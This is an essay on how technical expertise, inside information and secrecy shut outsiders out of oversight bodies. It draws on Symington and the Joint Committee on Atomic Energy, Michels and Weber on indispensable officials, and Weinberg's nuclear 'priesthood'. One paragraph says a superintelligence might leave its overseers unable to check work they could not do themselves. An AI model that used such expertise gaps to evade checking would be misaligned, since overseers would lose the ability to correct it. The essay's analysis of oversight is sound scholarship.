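# Technical expertise as a barrier that closes oversight bodies to outsiders

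## How expertise can shut people out of oversight

An oversight body, such as a safety regulator or a legislative committee, is a group whose job is to watch, approve or correct what another organization or a technology does. When the technology is dangerous and hard to understand, the body needs people who understand it. That need can keep outsiders away from the work. Outsiders are people who are affected by the body's decisions but are neither members nor staff, such as other legislators, independent scientists and people who live near a plant.

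Even powerful people can be outsiders. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri, sat for 18 years on the Senate Armed Services Committee. In 1971 he also joined the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the 18 members of Congress who oversaw the US nuclear program. *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service study of the Joint Committee, quotes a *New York Times* report by John Finney that Symington did not know, until he joined, how many atomic weapons the military had, where they were or even how the Pentagon bought them.

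Symington's own account is narrower but supports the same conclusion. He said that six days in Europe with other members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, in the spring of 1971, had taught him more about the strength of US forces there than "some 18 years on the Armed Services Committee". He was speaking on April 16, 1973, at a closed hearing whose edited transcript is the first part of the Joint Committee's *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology* (1973).

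It was not for want of asking. Symington also led a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1971) describes what happened when it questioned David Burchinal, a four-star general. Burchinal had secret written instructions to avoid certain questions. One thing he could not tell the senators was which European countries held the 7,000 American tactical nuclear weapons based on the continent. Symington asked the Pentagon for a copy of the instructions, and the Pentagon refused on the ground that they were for internal use. (The figure of 7,000 was in print by January 1971, so Symington cannot have been ignorant of every number, whatever Finney's summary suggests.)

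Much of the barrier he faced dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created both the Joint Committee and the agency it oversaw, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Quist's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that the AEC's five civilian commissioners took over all aspects of atomic energy from the Army. A second act, in 1954, gave the agency the job of both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. A 1974 law abolished the AEC and replaced it with two new agencies.

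The 1946 act was also the first US statute to set up a program for restricting the spread of information. Its central category is Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the 1954 act's definition, which covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information falls into the category because of its subject and stays there until the government removes it.

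### Entry and checking

An outsider may lack a place in the body (entry) or the means to test its judgments from outside (checking). In practice, checking requires documents, data, stated reasons and a chance to ask questions. Bodies often allow one without the other. A trial jury takes in ordinary citizens by lot but deliberates in private, so it is easy to enter and hard to check. Only lawyers sit on an appeals court, but they hear cases in public and publish their reasons, which any newspaper or law student can criticize.

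Senator Brien McMahon was the principal author of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and an original member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reports a speech he gave in Detroit in January 1949, just after he became the committee's chairman. He said he did not know whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, or how fast the AEC was making new ones. The commissioners, some senior officers and a few others knew. The law required the AEC to keep McMahon's committee "fully and currently informed", but he still lacked the number he needed to judge whether the AEC was building too few bombs or too many. The government did not officially reveal the current size of the arsenal until May 2010.

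In the opposite case, in 1974, outsiders gained some ability to check the Joint Committee but no seats on it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974) told President Ford that many members of Congress felt "inadequately informed" about nuclear matters. Congress had passed the bill, sponsored by Symington, to require the committee's members to report every year to both houses, using unclassified material as far as possible and in a setting where other members could ask for clarification. This was a fairly weak check, since the committee would write the reports about its own field and choose what went into them. The AEC did not object to the bill but thought it unnecessary because every member already had access to plenty of information. There were many published hearings, but the weapon totals had been cut from the published version of those Symington chaired the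 year before.

### Training, information and standing

People who call a subject "too technical" for outsiders may mean any of three barriers, each with its own remedy.

One barrier is a lack of specialist training in general technical skills, such as reactor physics or statistics, that people can learn outside the organization. Hiring someone who already has the training removes this barrier faster than education does. The Joint Committee depended on hired help. Congressional leaders chose its members, mostly senior politicians, for their experience and restraint rather than their knowledge of physics. The 1946 act let the committee employ experts, consultants and technicians as it saw fit. The committee averaged about 20 staff, at a time when most standing committees could have four professionals and six clerks.

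The hearing of April 1973 shows how such help works. As Major General Edward Giller of the AEC took the members through charts of the nuclear stockpile, Symington remarked that, according to Edward Bauser, the committee's staff director, there was also a B41 bomb. Giller replied that the chart included it under "other bombs" because he had tried to condense the data. A little earlier, Symington had questioned Giller's figure of 4,000 miles for the range of a new submarine missile, because witnesses at other hearings had said 4,500. Giller explained that the range depended on how many warheads the missile carried, and that with fewer it could reach about 5,000. Neither exchange uncovered a deception, but in both a general had to explain his figures to a politician who relied on a good assistant and his own memory of what other witnesses had told him.

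Outsiders can also be shut out because they lack inside information, the facts that people can learn only through the organization's own files and work. The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished this kind of official knowledge from trained skill. For example, even the best physicist could not have worked out from first principles which countries had American warheads on their soil. Disclosing the information removes this barrier.

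Some inside information is unavailable to outsiders only because nobody has got round to releasing it. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of American nuclear secrecy, told D’Agostino (2021) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that reviewers have examined only a small fraction of the classified records. Other information is withheld under official secrecy rules, which may or may not serve the task. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, found that government reviewers had blacked out the numbers of Minuteman and Titan II missiles (1,000 and 55) in Cold War documents, although anyone could look them up. Giller had given almost the same figures at the 1973 hearing and described them as public knowledge.

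Wellerstein explains why secrecy of that sort seemed reasonable to officials, though it can look absurd from outside. Releasing any single technical fact will probably do a little good, but in the worst case it might help some government or terrorist group towards a bomb, so waiting seems sensible. In Wellerstein's view, thousands of such decisions have together left nuclear policy isolated. In *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of scholarly reviews of Wellerstein's book, the legal scholar Sudha Setty points out that officials have used secrecy to cover up inefficiency and malfunction as well as to protect security.

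The remaining barrier is a lack of standing, which means not having the credential, security clearance or appointment that the rules require for taking part. Changing the rules removes it. On May 22, 1973, Symington opened another closed hearing, printed in the second part of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology* (1973), by complaining that the Joint Committee's rules did not let members of the House or Senate Armed Services Committees attend such sessions, let alone their staff, even though military policy was their ordinary work. Symington thought the resulting lack of coordination had cost taxpayers "at least quite a few billion dollars", though he offered no calculation.

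Rules about standing and secrecy tend to look more solid than they are. Wellerstein estimates that about three people drafted and proofread the Restricted Data clause, and that about seven wrote the guidelines the whole classification system is based on.

Standing also limits what a person can disclose. Wellerstein chose not to seek a clearance while researching the book because of the constraints it would bring, and he saw no value in knowing something he could not share. Symington accepted such constraints in 1971 and learned the totals. He told the 1973 hearing that he wanted to publish all testimony that would not help an enemy, but the published transcript has him saying only that the United States had "some tens of thousands" of nuclear weapons, with the word "deleted" in place of the exact counts. His colleagues on the Armed Services Committee knew about as much after his appointment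 as they had before it.

### Why it matters which barrier is at work

The right remedy depends on why outsiders stay out. Opening the files helps very little if the work itself is too difficult for them. Wellerstein gives the example of plutonium chemistry. He has not studied chemistry since high school, and would probably kill himself by accident if he were given the material and told what to do with it. If secrecy is what keeps outsiders out, opening the files helps a great deal, and a training program would waste their time.

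Symington's case comes close to a natural test. He received an appointment in 1971, and the information followed within months, most of it in six days. Nobody learns weapons physics in six days, so a lack of training cannot have kept those facts from him. The test is limited because the facts were simple, mainly counts and places. It is harder to judge whether a reactor's emergency cooling system will work in an accident, and a senator with every relevant document might still have no idea.

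The barriers also reinforce one another, which makes them harder to tell apart. A clearance is a matter of standing, but it decides who gets information. Restricted Data includes some of the material that students of the subject would want to learn from, so a secrecy rule can limit the number of trained people outside the government. A reputation for secrecy can also discourage people from studying a subject that is partly open to them. Wellerstein's example is the president's control over the use of nuclear weapons. Even scholars say that too much is secret for outsiders to know what they are talking about, although a good deal is public. Wellerstein believes that this deference had long-term effects on the size of the stockpile and the choice of weapons. That is a historian's judgment and hard to prove, but if it is even partly right, publishing documents will do less than one would hope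 until people believe they are entitled to an opinion about them.

### Where the main views part

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist who studied socialist parties before the First World War, argued that leaders become very hard to remove once nobody else knows how to do their work. Weber made a related argument about officials but gave more weight to the secrets they keep. Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, instead defended a permanent guard of nuclear experts, arguing that the technology would require one. Others argue that non-experts can judge experts reasonably well, much as a patient can choose between two surgeons without being able to operate.

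These writers disagree about how much of the exclusion comes from real difficulty and how much from secrecy. The case for a permanent guard is strongest if the difficulty is real and lasting, and each example like Symington's weakens it. They also disagree about whether outsiders can check work they could not do themselves. If outsiders can, a body made up entirely of specialists may still answer to the public. Otherwise, a closed membership is much more serious, because joining the body is the only protection outsiders could have.

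Artificial intelligence has taken the second disagreement to an extreme. A superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying to. An outsider who lacks the training to assess a reactor can get that training or hire someone who has it. With a superintelligence, there might be no such person to hire, and the oversight body's members, like everyone outside it, would have to judge work they could not do themselves.

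## Michels and Weber on why specialists are hard to replace or supervise

Before the First World War the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) was the largest and richest socialist party in the world, and it claimed to run itself democratically. Robert Michels was an active member from 1902 to 1907 and stood for parliament in a rural district near Marburg, where he won 8.5 percent of the vote. In 1911 he published the book known in English as *Political Parties*, which argued that the SPD was no more democratic inside than the old conservative parties it attacked. Drochon notes in *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy* that the criticism hurt partly because it came from one of the party's own people.

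Michels called his conclusion the iron law of oligarchy (rule by a few). He thought the leaders were not corrupt and generally meant well.

### How leaders become irreplaceable

Some workers' organizations began with rules that stopped anyone from becoming indispensable. In many early English trade unions, according to the book excerpts published as Michels's *Oligarchy* (1970), members took turns as delegates or drew lots. The Italian farm workers' leagues were stricter. A chief needed four-fifths of the votes to take office, and written authority signed by every member to open wage talks with an employer. Any member could look at the accounts at any time. This was partly to prevent mistrust, but it also let every member learn bookkeeping and enough of the league's business to take over the leadership.

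Such arrangements work only while the job is simple. As the unions grew, their delegates had to speak well in public and know a lot about law and business. Choosing them by lot became too risky, so members began to choose them for skill. By Michels' time, candidates for union secretary had to pass an examination in legal matters and letter-writing. The sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies wanted the SPD to examine its parliamentary candidates too.

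The leaders kept learning after they were chosen. A socialist deputy had to prepare for decisions on taxes and foreign policy, sat on parliamentary committees and learned the rules of procedure. The members who had elected him were at work all day and learned none of this. The gap in knowledge between them would have widened even if the members had picked their deputy at random, because much of the skill came from holding the office.

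After some years the members could no longer follow what their leaders were doing. They got summary reports, while committees settled the important questions in private. Michels says deputies created some of this difficulty, in good faith or bad, by using digressions and fine distinctions of terminology to surround simple matters with "a maze of obscurity to which they alone have the clue". Either way, the members lost what he calls technical control, which is much the same as the ability to check their leaders.

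The members could formally dismiss a leader whenever they liked, but they would have needed a substitute at once, and a substitute needed years of practice. Dismissing a famous leader would also have embarrassed the party in front of the whole country. Drochon lists the leaders' other advantages as inside information, control of the party's newspapers, and salaries that let them travel and put their case at the party's expense.

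Michels concluded that the principal cause of oligarchy in democratic parties was "the technical indispensability of leadership", meaning that members cannot replace their leaders because nobody else knows the work. He reached this conclusion by setting aside other causes: the leaders' habit of combining to protect their positions, the members' gratitude, and their general passivity. He never tried to measure how much each cause contributed, so "principal" is his judgment as an experienced observer, not a finding.

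The SPD's school in Berlin both supports the argument and shows a gap in it. From 1906 the school trained people who wanted jobs in the party or the unions. The party paid the teachers, and local branches supported the families of students who had given up their wages to attend. Michels reports that of 141 students, 52 were already officials, 49 got posts as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. (He assigns all 141 to the year 1910–11, but the first three courses had only 31, 33 and 26 students, so the figure may be a running total.) Michels thought such schools were creating a caste of officer cadets and widening the gulf between leaders and members, without anyone wishing it.

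The 40 who did not get jobs had taken the same course as the 49 who did, so they could have stood against a sitting official or told their workmates when one was bluffing. Michels says only that people in their position tended to be discontented with the party. The rest of his account suggests that they posed little threat to officials because, despite their specialist training, they lacked the inside information that came with office. They also lacked standing, because German members distrusted newcomers so much that someone who had carried a party card for eight or ten years might still count as "young".

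Total membership in American unions rose from about 400,000 in 1897 to well over two million in 1903, and in the years up to 1914 union officials began to stay longer in office and behave more like professionals. Michels would have predicted this change, but it does not show whether officials changed because the work was difficult or simply because the unions had so many members.

### The threat to resign

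Michels collected cases in which a leader's offer to resign frightened members, which suggests that they could not easily do without him. In 1864 Julius Vahlteich proposed a change in the rules of the General Association of German Workers. Its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, told the members that he would leave unless they protected him from such friction, and they expelled Vahlteich. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament gave up their seats after quarrelling with the party's members over a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them, which strengthened the deputies' position.

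Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who had founded the German Empire, used the same method on Emperor William I. Whenever the emperor showed signs of acting independently, Bismarck handed in his resignation. William was old and could not direct affairs himself, so he gave way.

Some of Michels' examples have little to do with skill. King Frederick William IV of Prussia got his way with the liberals by threatening to abdicate, which worked because his heir was even more hostile to them. Some Italian socialist deputies voted against their own members' wishes at a party congress in 1904 and then offered to resign. The party forgave them to avoid the trouble and expense of new elections, in which it might have lost the seats. In both cases people kept a leader because replacing him looked worse, and they would have done so even if he had known very little.

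### Weber on officials and their masters

Max Weber, who was Michels' mentor, found a similar dependence in the modern state. His chapter "Bureaucracy", reprinted in *Theoretical Genealogies*, describes trained, full-time officials who work by fixed rules and keep written files. Weber argues that the political master, meaning the person or body these officials serve, is always "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert".

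Weber applies this to every sort of master. The people are dilettantes even if they have the right to hold referendums and remove officials, and so is a parliament even if it can bring down the government. A monarch is a dilettante too. Frederick the Great's angry decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia came to nothing because his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

The list also includes an aristocratic council that recruits its own members, which is the closest example in it to a closed oversight body. Weber does not explain in that passage why such a council would still have the problem, even though it can choose whom it likes and keep them for decades. But he makes the related point in his political essays that a minister who has risen from the ranks of the specialist officials often still knows less about the department's business than the permanent under-secretary.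 So part of the official's advantage must come from handling the work every day, and people who move up to supervise the work begin to lose it.

Officials then try to increase their lead by keeping what they know secret. Weber accepted that some secrecy is necessary, since diplomats cannot negotiate entirely in public, armies have to conceal their plans, and firms have to protect themselves from competitors. But he thought officials fanatically defended the "official secret" far beyond the cases where their work required it. If parliament tried to investigate for itself, they would resist, because an ill-informed parliament is weak and suits them better.

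Harper's *Weber* (2009), a commentary on this passage, goes further than Weber in claiming that governments have, more often than not, invoked secrecy to hide foolish, corrupt or even criminal conduct. Weber did not count such cases, and it is hard to see how anyone could. His claim was about officials' motives and does not depend on misconduct, since an official with nothing to hide would still rather work unsupervised.

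### Skills, files and secrets

Weber explains the official's advantage most clearly in *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland* (1918), a long essay on the German parliament. The English version in Weber's *Political Writings* is titled "Parliament and Government in Germany under a New Political Order", but English writers often call it "Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany". Weber writes that the power of all officials rests on knowledge as well as on the division of labour itself, and he separates that knowledge into two parts.

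Weber distinguishes officials' specialist training from their inside information, which he calls *Dienstwissen* (official information). To make up for its lack of training, a parliament has to question experts under oath, with the responsible officials present. To get the facts, it may have to read the files, inspect places or examine witnesses. Germany's Reichstag had no right to do any of this. Weber wrote that it was condemned to "amateurish stupidity" because it could not question experts, and to ignorance because it could not get the facts.

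Weber saw no good reason to keep the facts from parliament. He argued that officials had turned official information into secret information, and that this secrecy was in the end "merely a device to protect the administration from control". It did most harm at the top of the administration, because junior officials had superiors who could check them, while the heads, who dealt with the political questions, had nobody above them who knew enough to do so.

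Stuart Symington's experience in the US Senate fits this account well, since the facts about nuclear weapons that he had lacked were *Dienstwissen*.

In "Bureaucracy", Weber says that private businesses are the one group that knows more than state officials, at least in their own field, because a firm that miscalculates loses money and may go under, while an official who gets a statistic wrong loses nothing directly. Business secrets are also safer, since a firm's books are harder to get at than a ministry's files. As a result, government attempts to steer the economy often have unintended effects or no effect at all.

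This makes regulating a company harder than supervising a ministry. A parliament that wants to know what a ministry is doing can at least give it orders. A regulator may understand the industry less well than the firms do, and the firms own the records. Companies that develop advanced AI hold business secrets of this kind.

### Does being needed give people power?

Weber shared much with Michels, but he did not accept that people are powerful because others need them. He told Michels so in a letter of November 1906, quoted in an editors' note to "Bureaucracy." Some socialists believed that workers were bound to gain power because the economy could not run without them. Weber replied that indispensability in the economic process meant "nothing, absolutely nothing" for the power of a class. He argued that in ancient societies where no citizen worked, slaves had been far more necessary than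 modern workers were, and that medieval peasants and the black workers of the American South had been indispensable too.

The letter came five years before *Political Parties* and dealt with workers, so it cannot be a reply to what the book says about leaders. In "Bureaucracy", however, Weber extends the point to officials, arguing that the state's growing need for millions of them does not determine how much power they have, just as the need for slaves did not determine how much power the slaves had. Shaw (2013) writes in *Max Weber on Democracy* that Weber's claims about the indispensability of leadership were essential to the development of Michels' views on parties.

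Still, the example of slaves is a real problem for Michels, who wrote that a leader's "principal source of power is found in his indispensability". Slaves were indispensable but did not rule, so his argument needs to explain what Lassalle had that they lacked.

Most obviously, Lassalle could leave and let the association manage without him, whereas a slave who refused to work faced violence. A threat to leave is more believable when the person has less to lose by it. Weber observed that only officials with property of their own could afford to risk their posts, and that rulers therefore gained power by recruiting officials from families without property. In 1899 a group of landowning officials who sat in parliament defied the Kaiser over a bill to build a canal, a risk that an official who lived on his salary would have been more reluctant to take. The government suspended them, but only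 for a time.

Weber's reasoning counts against part of Michels' case. Most of the SPD's officials lived on their salaries, so they should have been easy to control. Their American counterparts had other job options. In the late nineteenth century, union officials there fairly often left to advise employers on labour relations, especially if the members had just voted them out.

To take advantage of being indispensable, people also have to act together. An economy may need slaves as a group even though their owners can replace any one of them. Weber thought the same was true of officials, and called the individual bureaucrat a small cog in a machine. The machine is nearly impossible to do without, but because it runs on rules and habit, it will work for anyone who gets control of it. An occupying army need only change the people at the top. The party leaders Michels described were few and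 knew one another well. In some places they took turns nominating each other as delegates to party congresses. He wrote that they always won struggles with the members, provided that they stayed united.

Finally, specialists are secure only if nobody else can do their job. Monarchs could get rid of awkward officials because there were always others hoping for promotion. Michels concedes that when party leaders gave way to their members, it was usually to protect themselves from a new group of leaders who were about to displace them. Members who could not run the party themselves could still replace its leaders if a rival appeared.

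Michels and Weber both use Bismarck as an example. Michels describes him as an indispensable minister whose threats to resign always succeeded. Weber describes what happened when he did resign, in 1890, and was surprised to see his ministers carry on much as before. Bismarck had spent years removing every independent statesman from the government so that he would have no rivals, and the obedient administrators who remained served the next chancellor in the same way.

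Bismarck's power seems to have rested on William I's belief that the empire would fall into chaos without him. A new emperor, William II, dismissed him and found that the daily work of government, at least, went on. Weber thought the country suffered badly in the long run from being left with officials and no political leaders. Michels partly saw that a belief in someone's indispensability could be mistaken, since he writes of indispensability "real or supposed". A master who does not understand the work cannot easily tell which it is, and the only sure test is to let the expert leave. That risk may be worth taking with a party secretary, but it is much harder to justify with an expert who runs a reactor.

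Weber still thought officials were powerful, and he called the power of a fully developed bureaucracy "overtowering" under normal conditions. But he argued that one has to judge people's power by who can replace them and what they can hide, because how badly others need them is not enough to establish it.

### Weber's remedies

Weber did not expect the gap in knowledge to close. He thought specialist training was indispensable for finding the means to a political goal, and that the specialist's advantage over the minister was as it should be. But he held that choosing the goal was "not a matter of expertise", and that a specialist had no special claim to decide it. He therefore looked for ways for people to keep control of specialists who knew more than they did.

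One old way to supervise experts was to make them argue with one another. As their work became more specialized, Weber writes, princes surrounded themselves with permanent councils. The responsible expert submitted a written paper, the other members gave their opinions with reasons, and the prince decided. This let him use expert knowledge while keeping "one expert in check by others". Weber declined to say how well the method worked in general. It was slow, and rulers gave it up when they wanted quick decisions from a single head of government. It also depends on experts being willing to disagree in front of the prince. The leaders Michels describes, who hid their quarrels from the members whenever their position was in danger, would have been poorly suited to such a council.

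Public criticism can also help a ruler supervise officials. Weber thought that a constitutional king with public support often had more influence over the administration than an absolute monarch, because the absolute monarch learned about the officials' work only from the officials. A king with a parliament and a press could also hear what other people thought of it. A ruler who silences critics therefore learns less about what his officials do.

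Weber doubted that ordinary people could contribute much to such criticism. In a letter to Michels, Weber (1908) called the "will of the people" a fiction and compared it to a will of boot buyers that was supposed to determine how the shoemaker did his job. People who buy shoes know where the shoe pinches, he wrote, but never how to make it better. Although he meant this as a put-down, it gives the public a necessary role, because the shoemaker cannot feel the pinch and needs buyers to report it. But they can report it only after wearing the shoes. "Bureaucracy" likewise assumes that laymen can judge officials' competence only from experience, after the officials have served.

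Weber's most detailed remedy was a parliamentary right of inquiry. In May 1917 he drafted bills, published in *Zur Politik im Weltkrieg* (1984), to let Reichstag committees hold investigations. In the 1918 essay he explained that committees would be able to call experts and officials, question them under oath and see the files. He did not want them to spend their time producing fat volumes of findings. He thought they should use the power occasionally and otherwise keep it as a "rod", so that heads of departments would give proper answers to avoid an inquiry.

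He also saw that a majority in parliament might protect its friends in government by voting against inquiries or setting up weak ones. He therefore proposed giving a minority, say a hundred of the Reichstag's 397 members, the right to demand an inquiry. The minority would sit on the committee, ask its own questions and publish its own report.

The proposed right of inquiry went into the Weimar constitution of 1919 and then into the West German constitution of 1949, which lets a quarter of the members of parliament force an investigation. According to *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities*, the right includes powers to take evidence that normally belong to criminal investigations, and Germany's highest court was still ruling on its use in April 2002.

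A right to ask questions is of little use to people who do not know what to ask. Weber wanted professional members of parliament with their own offices, staff and sources of information. He had seen how much one determined deputy, Eugen Richter, could learn. Richter was unpopular even within his own party, but he worked extraordinarily hard and knew the budget better than anyone. Weber thought he was probably the last deputy who could trace every penny the war minister had spent, "down to the last canteen". Officials in the war ministry told Weber that Richter annoyed them but that they admired him. Richter had no post there and worked from published accounts, which suggests that some of what officials know is open to anyone prepared to make studying it a full-time job.

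Weber made large exceptions for trade secrets, military technology and ongoing foreign negotiations. During the war the Reichstag's Main Committee discussed submarine warfare in front of so many people that hundreds knew the secrets, and distorted versions reached the newspapers. Weber called this a scandal and wanted a small committee, bound to confidentiality, to handle such subjects.

The exceptions are broad. Nuclear weapons involve both military technology and foreign policy, so Weber's rules would have sent most questions about them to a small confidential committee. The US Congress set up a very similar committee in 1946. Weber does not say how the rest of parliament could tell whether the small committee was doing its job. The committee would presumably have the same advantages over other members that the officials had over the committee, namely better information and a good reason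 not to share it.

### The union whose members voted their leaders out

The best-known exception to Michels' law is the International Typographical Union, which organized typesetters in North America. For decades it had two parties that ran candidates for the top offices, and each often won. Most other American unions had only one effective group of leaders, who stayed until they retired or died.

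Seymour Martin Lipset, whose father belonged to the union, set out with Martin Trow and James Coleman to explain it. Their book *Union Democracy* (1956) combined a history of the union with voting records from its local branches and a survey of more than 400 printers in New York, its largest branch. AcaWiki's *Union democracy* calls the book a long, detailed rebuttal of Michels.

They found several things that set printers apart. Many worked nights or odd hours and spent their free time with other printers. They had their own clubs and sports teams, which the union's leaders did not control. Printers who took part in this social life knew more about union politics and were more active in it. The clubs also gave people practice in running meetings and making speeches, and helped candidates without a union post become known.

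The union's history helped too. Strong local branches had existed before the national organization and kept much of their independence. Members had come to regard organized opposition as normal. In many other unions, leaders could portray an opponent as a traitor helping the employers, and members believed them.

Much of this probably comes down to a small gap in skill between officers and members. Typesetters had to read and spell well and were among the better-paid manual workers, so many of them could do an officer's job. Losing an election was also less damaging. A defeated president could go back to setting type for a decent wage among people who respected the trade, while in most unions a defeated leader faced a steep fall in income and status and so had good reason to try to stay in office.

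Printers behaved quite differently in the SPD branch Michels knew in Marburg. The branch was small, and Drochon reports that it included a significant number of printing workers. They deferred to university-educated intellectuals, whom they relied on to write the books they printed. So being a printer does not by itself make someone hard to lead. It may have mattered more how much the members differed from their leaders, who were scholars in Marburg but fellow printers in the American union.

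A small gap is probably not the whole explanation, though. Other crafts had skilled and fairly well-paid members, but their unions did not develop lasting two-party systems. Dockworkers on the Pacific coast of the United States have kept up a strong rank-and-file democracy in a trade that requires far less schooling than typesetting. It seems more likely that the small gap supplied people who could replace the leaders, while the clubs and parties organized them into an alternative. The 40 graduates of the Berlin school who went back to manual labour had the skill but no opposition party to put them forward.

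The study covers a single, unusual union, so it cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. Lipset, Trow and Coleman thought the conditions were so rare that their own conclusions were almost as gloomy as Michels'.

### Is the law made of iron?

Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that much of what Michels wrote still holds true, and that large parties have "at least a tendency" to fall under the control of their professional functionaries. The evidence for anything stronger, such as an iron law, is thin. Drochon describes a study by the historian Andrew Bonnell of the party's Marburg branch, where small artisans and independent craftsmen dominated. Bonnell concluded that Michels had seen little of the industrial workers who filled the party in cities such as Berlin, and may have mistaken the deference of one small university town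 for the nature of the masses. Weber had raised much the same objection in December 1910, when he thanked Michels by letter for an advance copy of the book and said that workers in the big cities were more defiant.

Michels's definition of democracy is also a problem. According to Drochon, he meant direct rule by members, with no real place for representation. Lipset complained that any separation between leaders and followers would then disprove democracy, which makes Michels's law true of every large organization by definition. Even the printers' union would fail the test, since it had officers whose jobs most members could not have taken over immediately. Yet it plainly mattered to the printers that they could remove one set of officers and put in another.

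Drochon defends Michels by replying that critics have mostly ignored the end of the book. Michels names two things there that weaken oligarchy, and Drochon calls them palliatives. One is education, because better-educated members are harder to mislead. Michels had noticed that leaders never had as much authority over the well-to-do as over the poor. The other is competition between groups of leaders. Drochon uses this competition to build a "dynamic" theory, in which a few people always rule and democracy consists of continually challenging how far their rule extends. Michels compared democracy to the treasure in a fable, in which a dying peasant tells his sons that there is treasure in the field. They never find any, but their digging improves the soil.

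This is a good defence of Michels, but it means his "iron law of oligarchy" is not absolute. If education and competition can loosen the leaders' hold, then the strength of that hold varies between organizations, and one can ask why. The printers' union is then an ordinary case at the favourable end of the range, where the leaders' hold is weak.

It is less clear how much these palliatives would help with a secret technology. Both work only if people outside the leadership can learn the work. Printers could learn it in their clubs and at their trade, and Richter could learn it from the published budget. A physicist without a clearance in 1950 had as much education as anyone could ask for, but could not compete with people who had seen the files.

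## Weinberg's case for a permanent guard of nuclear experts

Alvin Weinberg believed that nuclear power would need, for as long as anyone could foresee, the kind of specialists Michels distrusted, those whom no outsider could replace. He had worked among such people since 1941. Roberto and Nestor (2014) recount in *Alvin M. Weinberg* that he joined the wartime bomb project in Chicago that year, designed reactors under the physicist Eugene Wigner, and moved in 1945 to what became Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which he directed from 1955 to 1973.

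Weinberg cared most about the breeder, a reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it burns. A breeder can use about half of natural uranium, compared with about 2 percent for an ordinary reactor. In his 1994 autobiography, excerpted in Energy From Thorium's *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg's autobiography* (2022), he says he became "obsessed with the idea that humankind's whole future depended on the breeder", because he thought poor countries could never live as well as rich ones without cheap, inexhaustible energy. Despite having so much at stake, he stressed how much the technology would demand of people.

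### The terms of the bargain

Weinberg's "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", a 1971 lecture published in *Science* in July 1972, is best known for saying that "we nuclear people" had made a Faustian bargain with society. (In the legend, Faust promises the devil his soul in return for knowledge and power.) The nuclear people offered an endless supply of energy that would hardly pollute if they handled it properly. In return, society had to provide constant vigilance and institutions that lasted much longer than it was used to. Weinberg quoted the passage again in a 1995 sequel.

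Weinberg thought vigilance was the easier part, since it meant using the best techniques and very good staff. He was less sure about longevity and hoped it might be unnecessary. Even waste buried in a salt mine might need somebody to stop people from drilling into it in the distant future. He compared the commitment to farming. Once people depended on crops, they had to till and irrigate the land every year and keep the skill alive, because hunting and gathering would no longer feed them all.

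The comparison with farming supports the case for a permanent skill better than the case for a permanent guard, because most people in farming societies knew how to farm and no small group could keep the knowledge to itself.

### Weinberg's priesthood and two others

In the 1972 article, Weinberg applied the word "priesthood" to soldiers. He wrote that nuclear weapons had created a "military priesthood", which prevented their accidental use and on which everyone's survival in a way depended. He then extended the idea by analogy to reactors and their waste, saying that peaceful nuclear energy would probably make similar demands, possibly for longer.

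The New York Sun's obituary, *Alvin Weinberg, 91, Directed Oak Ridge Lab*, lists "nuclear priesthood" among Weinberg's catch phrases. This is fair to his idea but merges the two halves of his comparison. In his detailed proposals of the late 1970s, he wrote of a "cadre", which suggests a well-trained staff without the overtones of secret knowledge.

Weinberg's priesthood is often confused with two others. In *The New Priesthood* (1965), the physicist Ralph Lapp warned about the influence of scientists who advised the US government. The "atomic priesthood" comes from Thomas Sebeok, a scholar of signs and communication, who wrote a report on warning distant generations about nuclear waste. Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025) dates the report to 1984. In Sebeok's *Pandora's Box*, only a commission of physicists, linguists and other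 scholars would know the truth about a burial site, while a false legend and a yearly ritual kept everyone else away. Weinberg's cadre would have excluded people mainly because its work was difficult, whereas Sebeok's plan relied on deliberate secrecy.

### Why reactors might need a guard

Unlike a coal plant, a reactor stays hot after its staff leave. In *Nuclear Energy*, written just after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, Weinberg explains that the radioactivity in a large reactor gives off about 200,000 kilowatts of heat while the reactor is running and about 8,500 kilowatts one week after shutdown. The fuel will melt unless someone keeps it cool. At Three Mile Island, two closed valves had disabled a backup water system, and several malfunctions and operator mistakes made things worse. Nobody could have trained a new crew during the accident. If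 a country lost its reactor engineers through war or neglect, it would have the same problem at every plant at once.

The danger also outlasts many governments. Weinberg thought old reactors would take about a century to become fairly harmless, and the most radioactive waste about a thousand years.

Some of the knowledge is also dangerous to spread. Breeders need chemical plants to extract plutonium from used fuel, and plutonium can be used in bombs. The economist Allen Kneese, who opposed the bargain in *The Faustian Bargain* (1973), cited an estimate that plutonium might sell for around $5,000 a pound on an illegal market, about as much as heroin. This is a good reason to let only a small, vetted staff know how the plutonium is stored and guarded. But it hardly justifies hiding how often a cooling pump fails, because that information matters a great deal to people living nearby and would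 be of little use to a bomb-maker.

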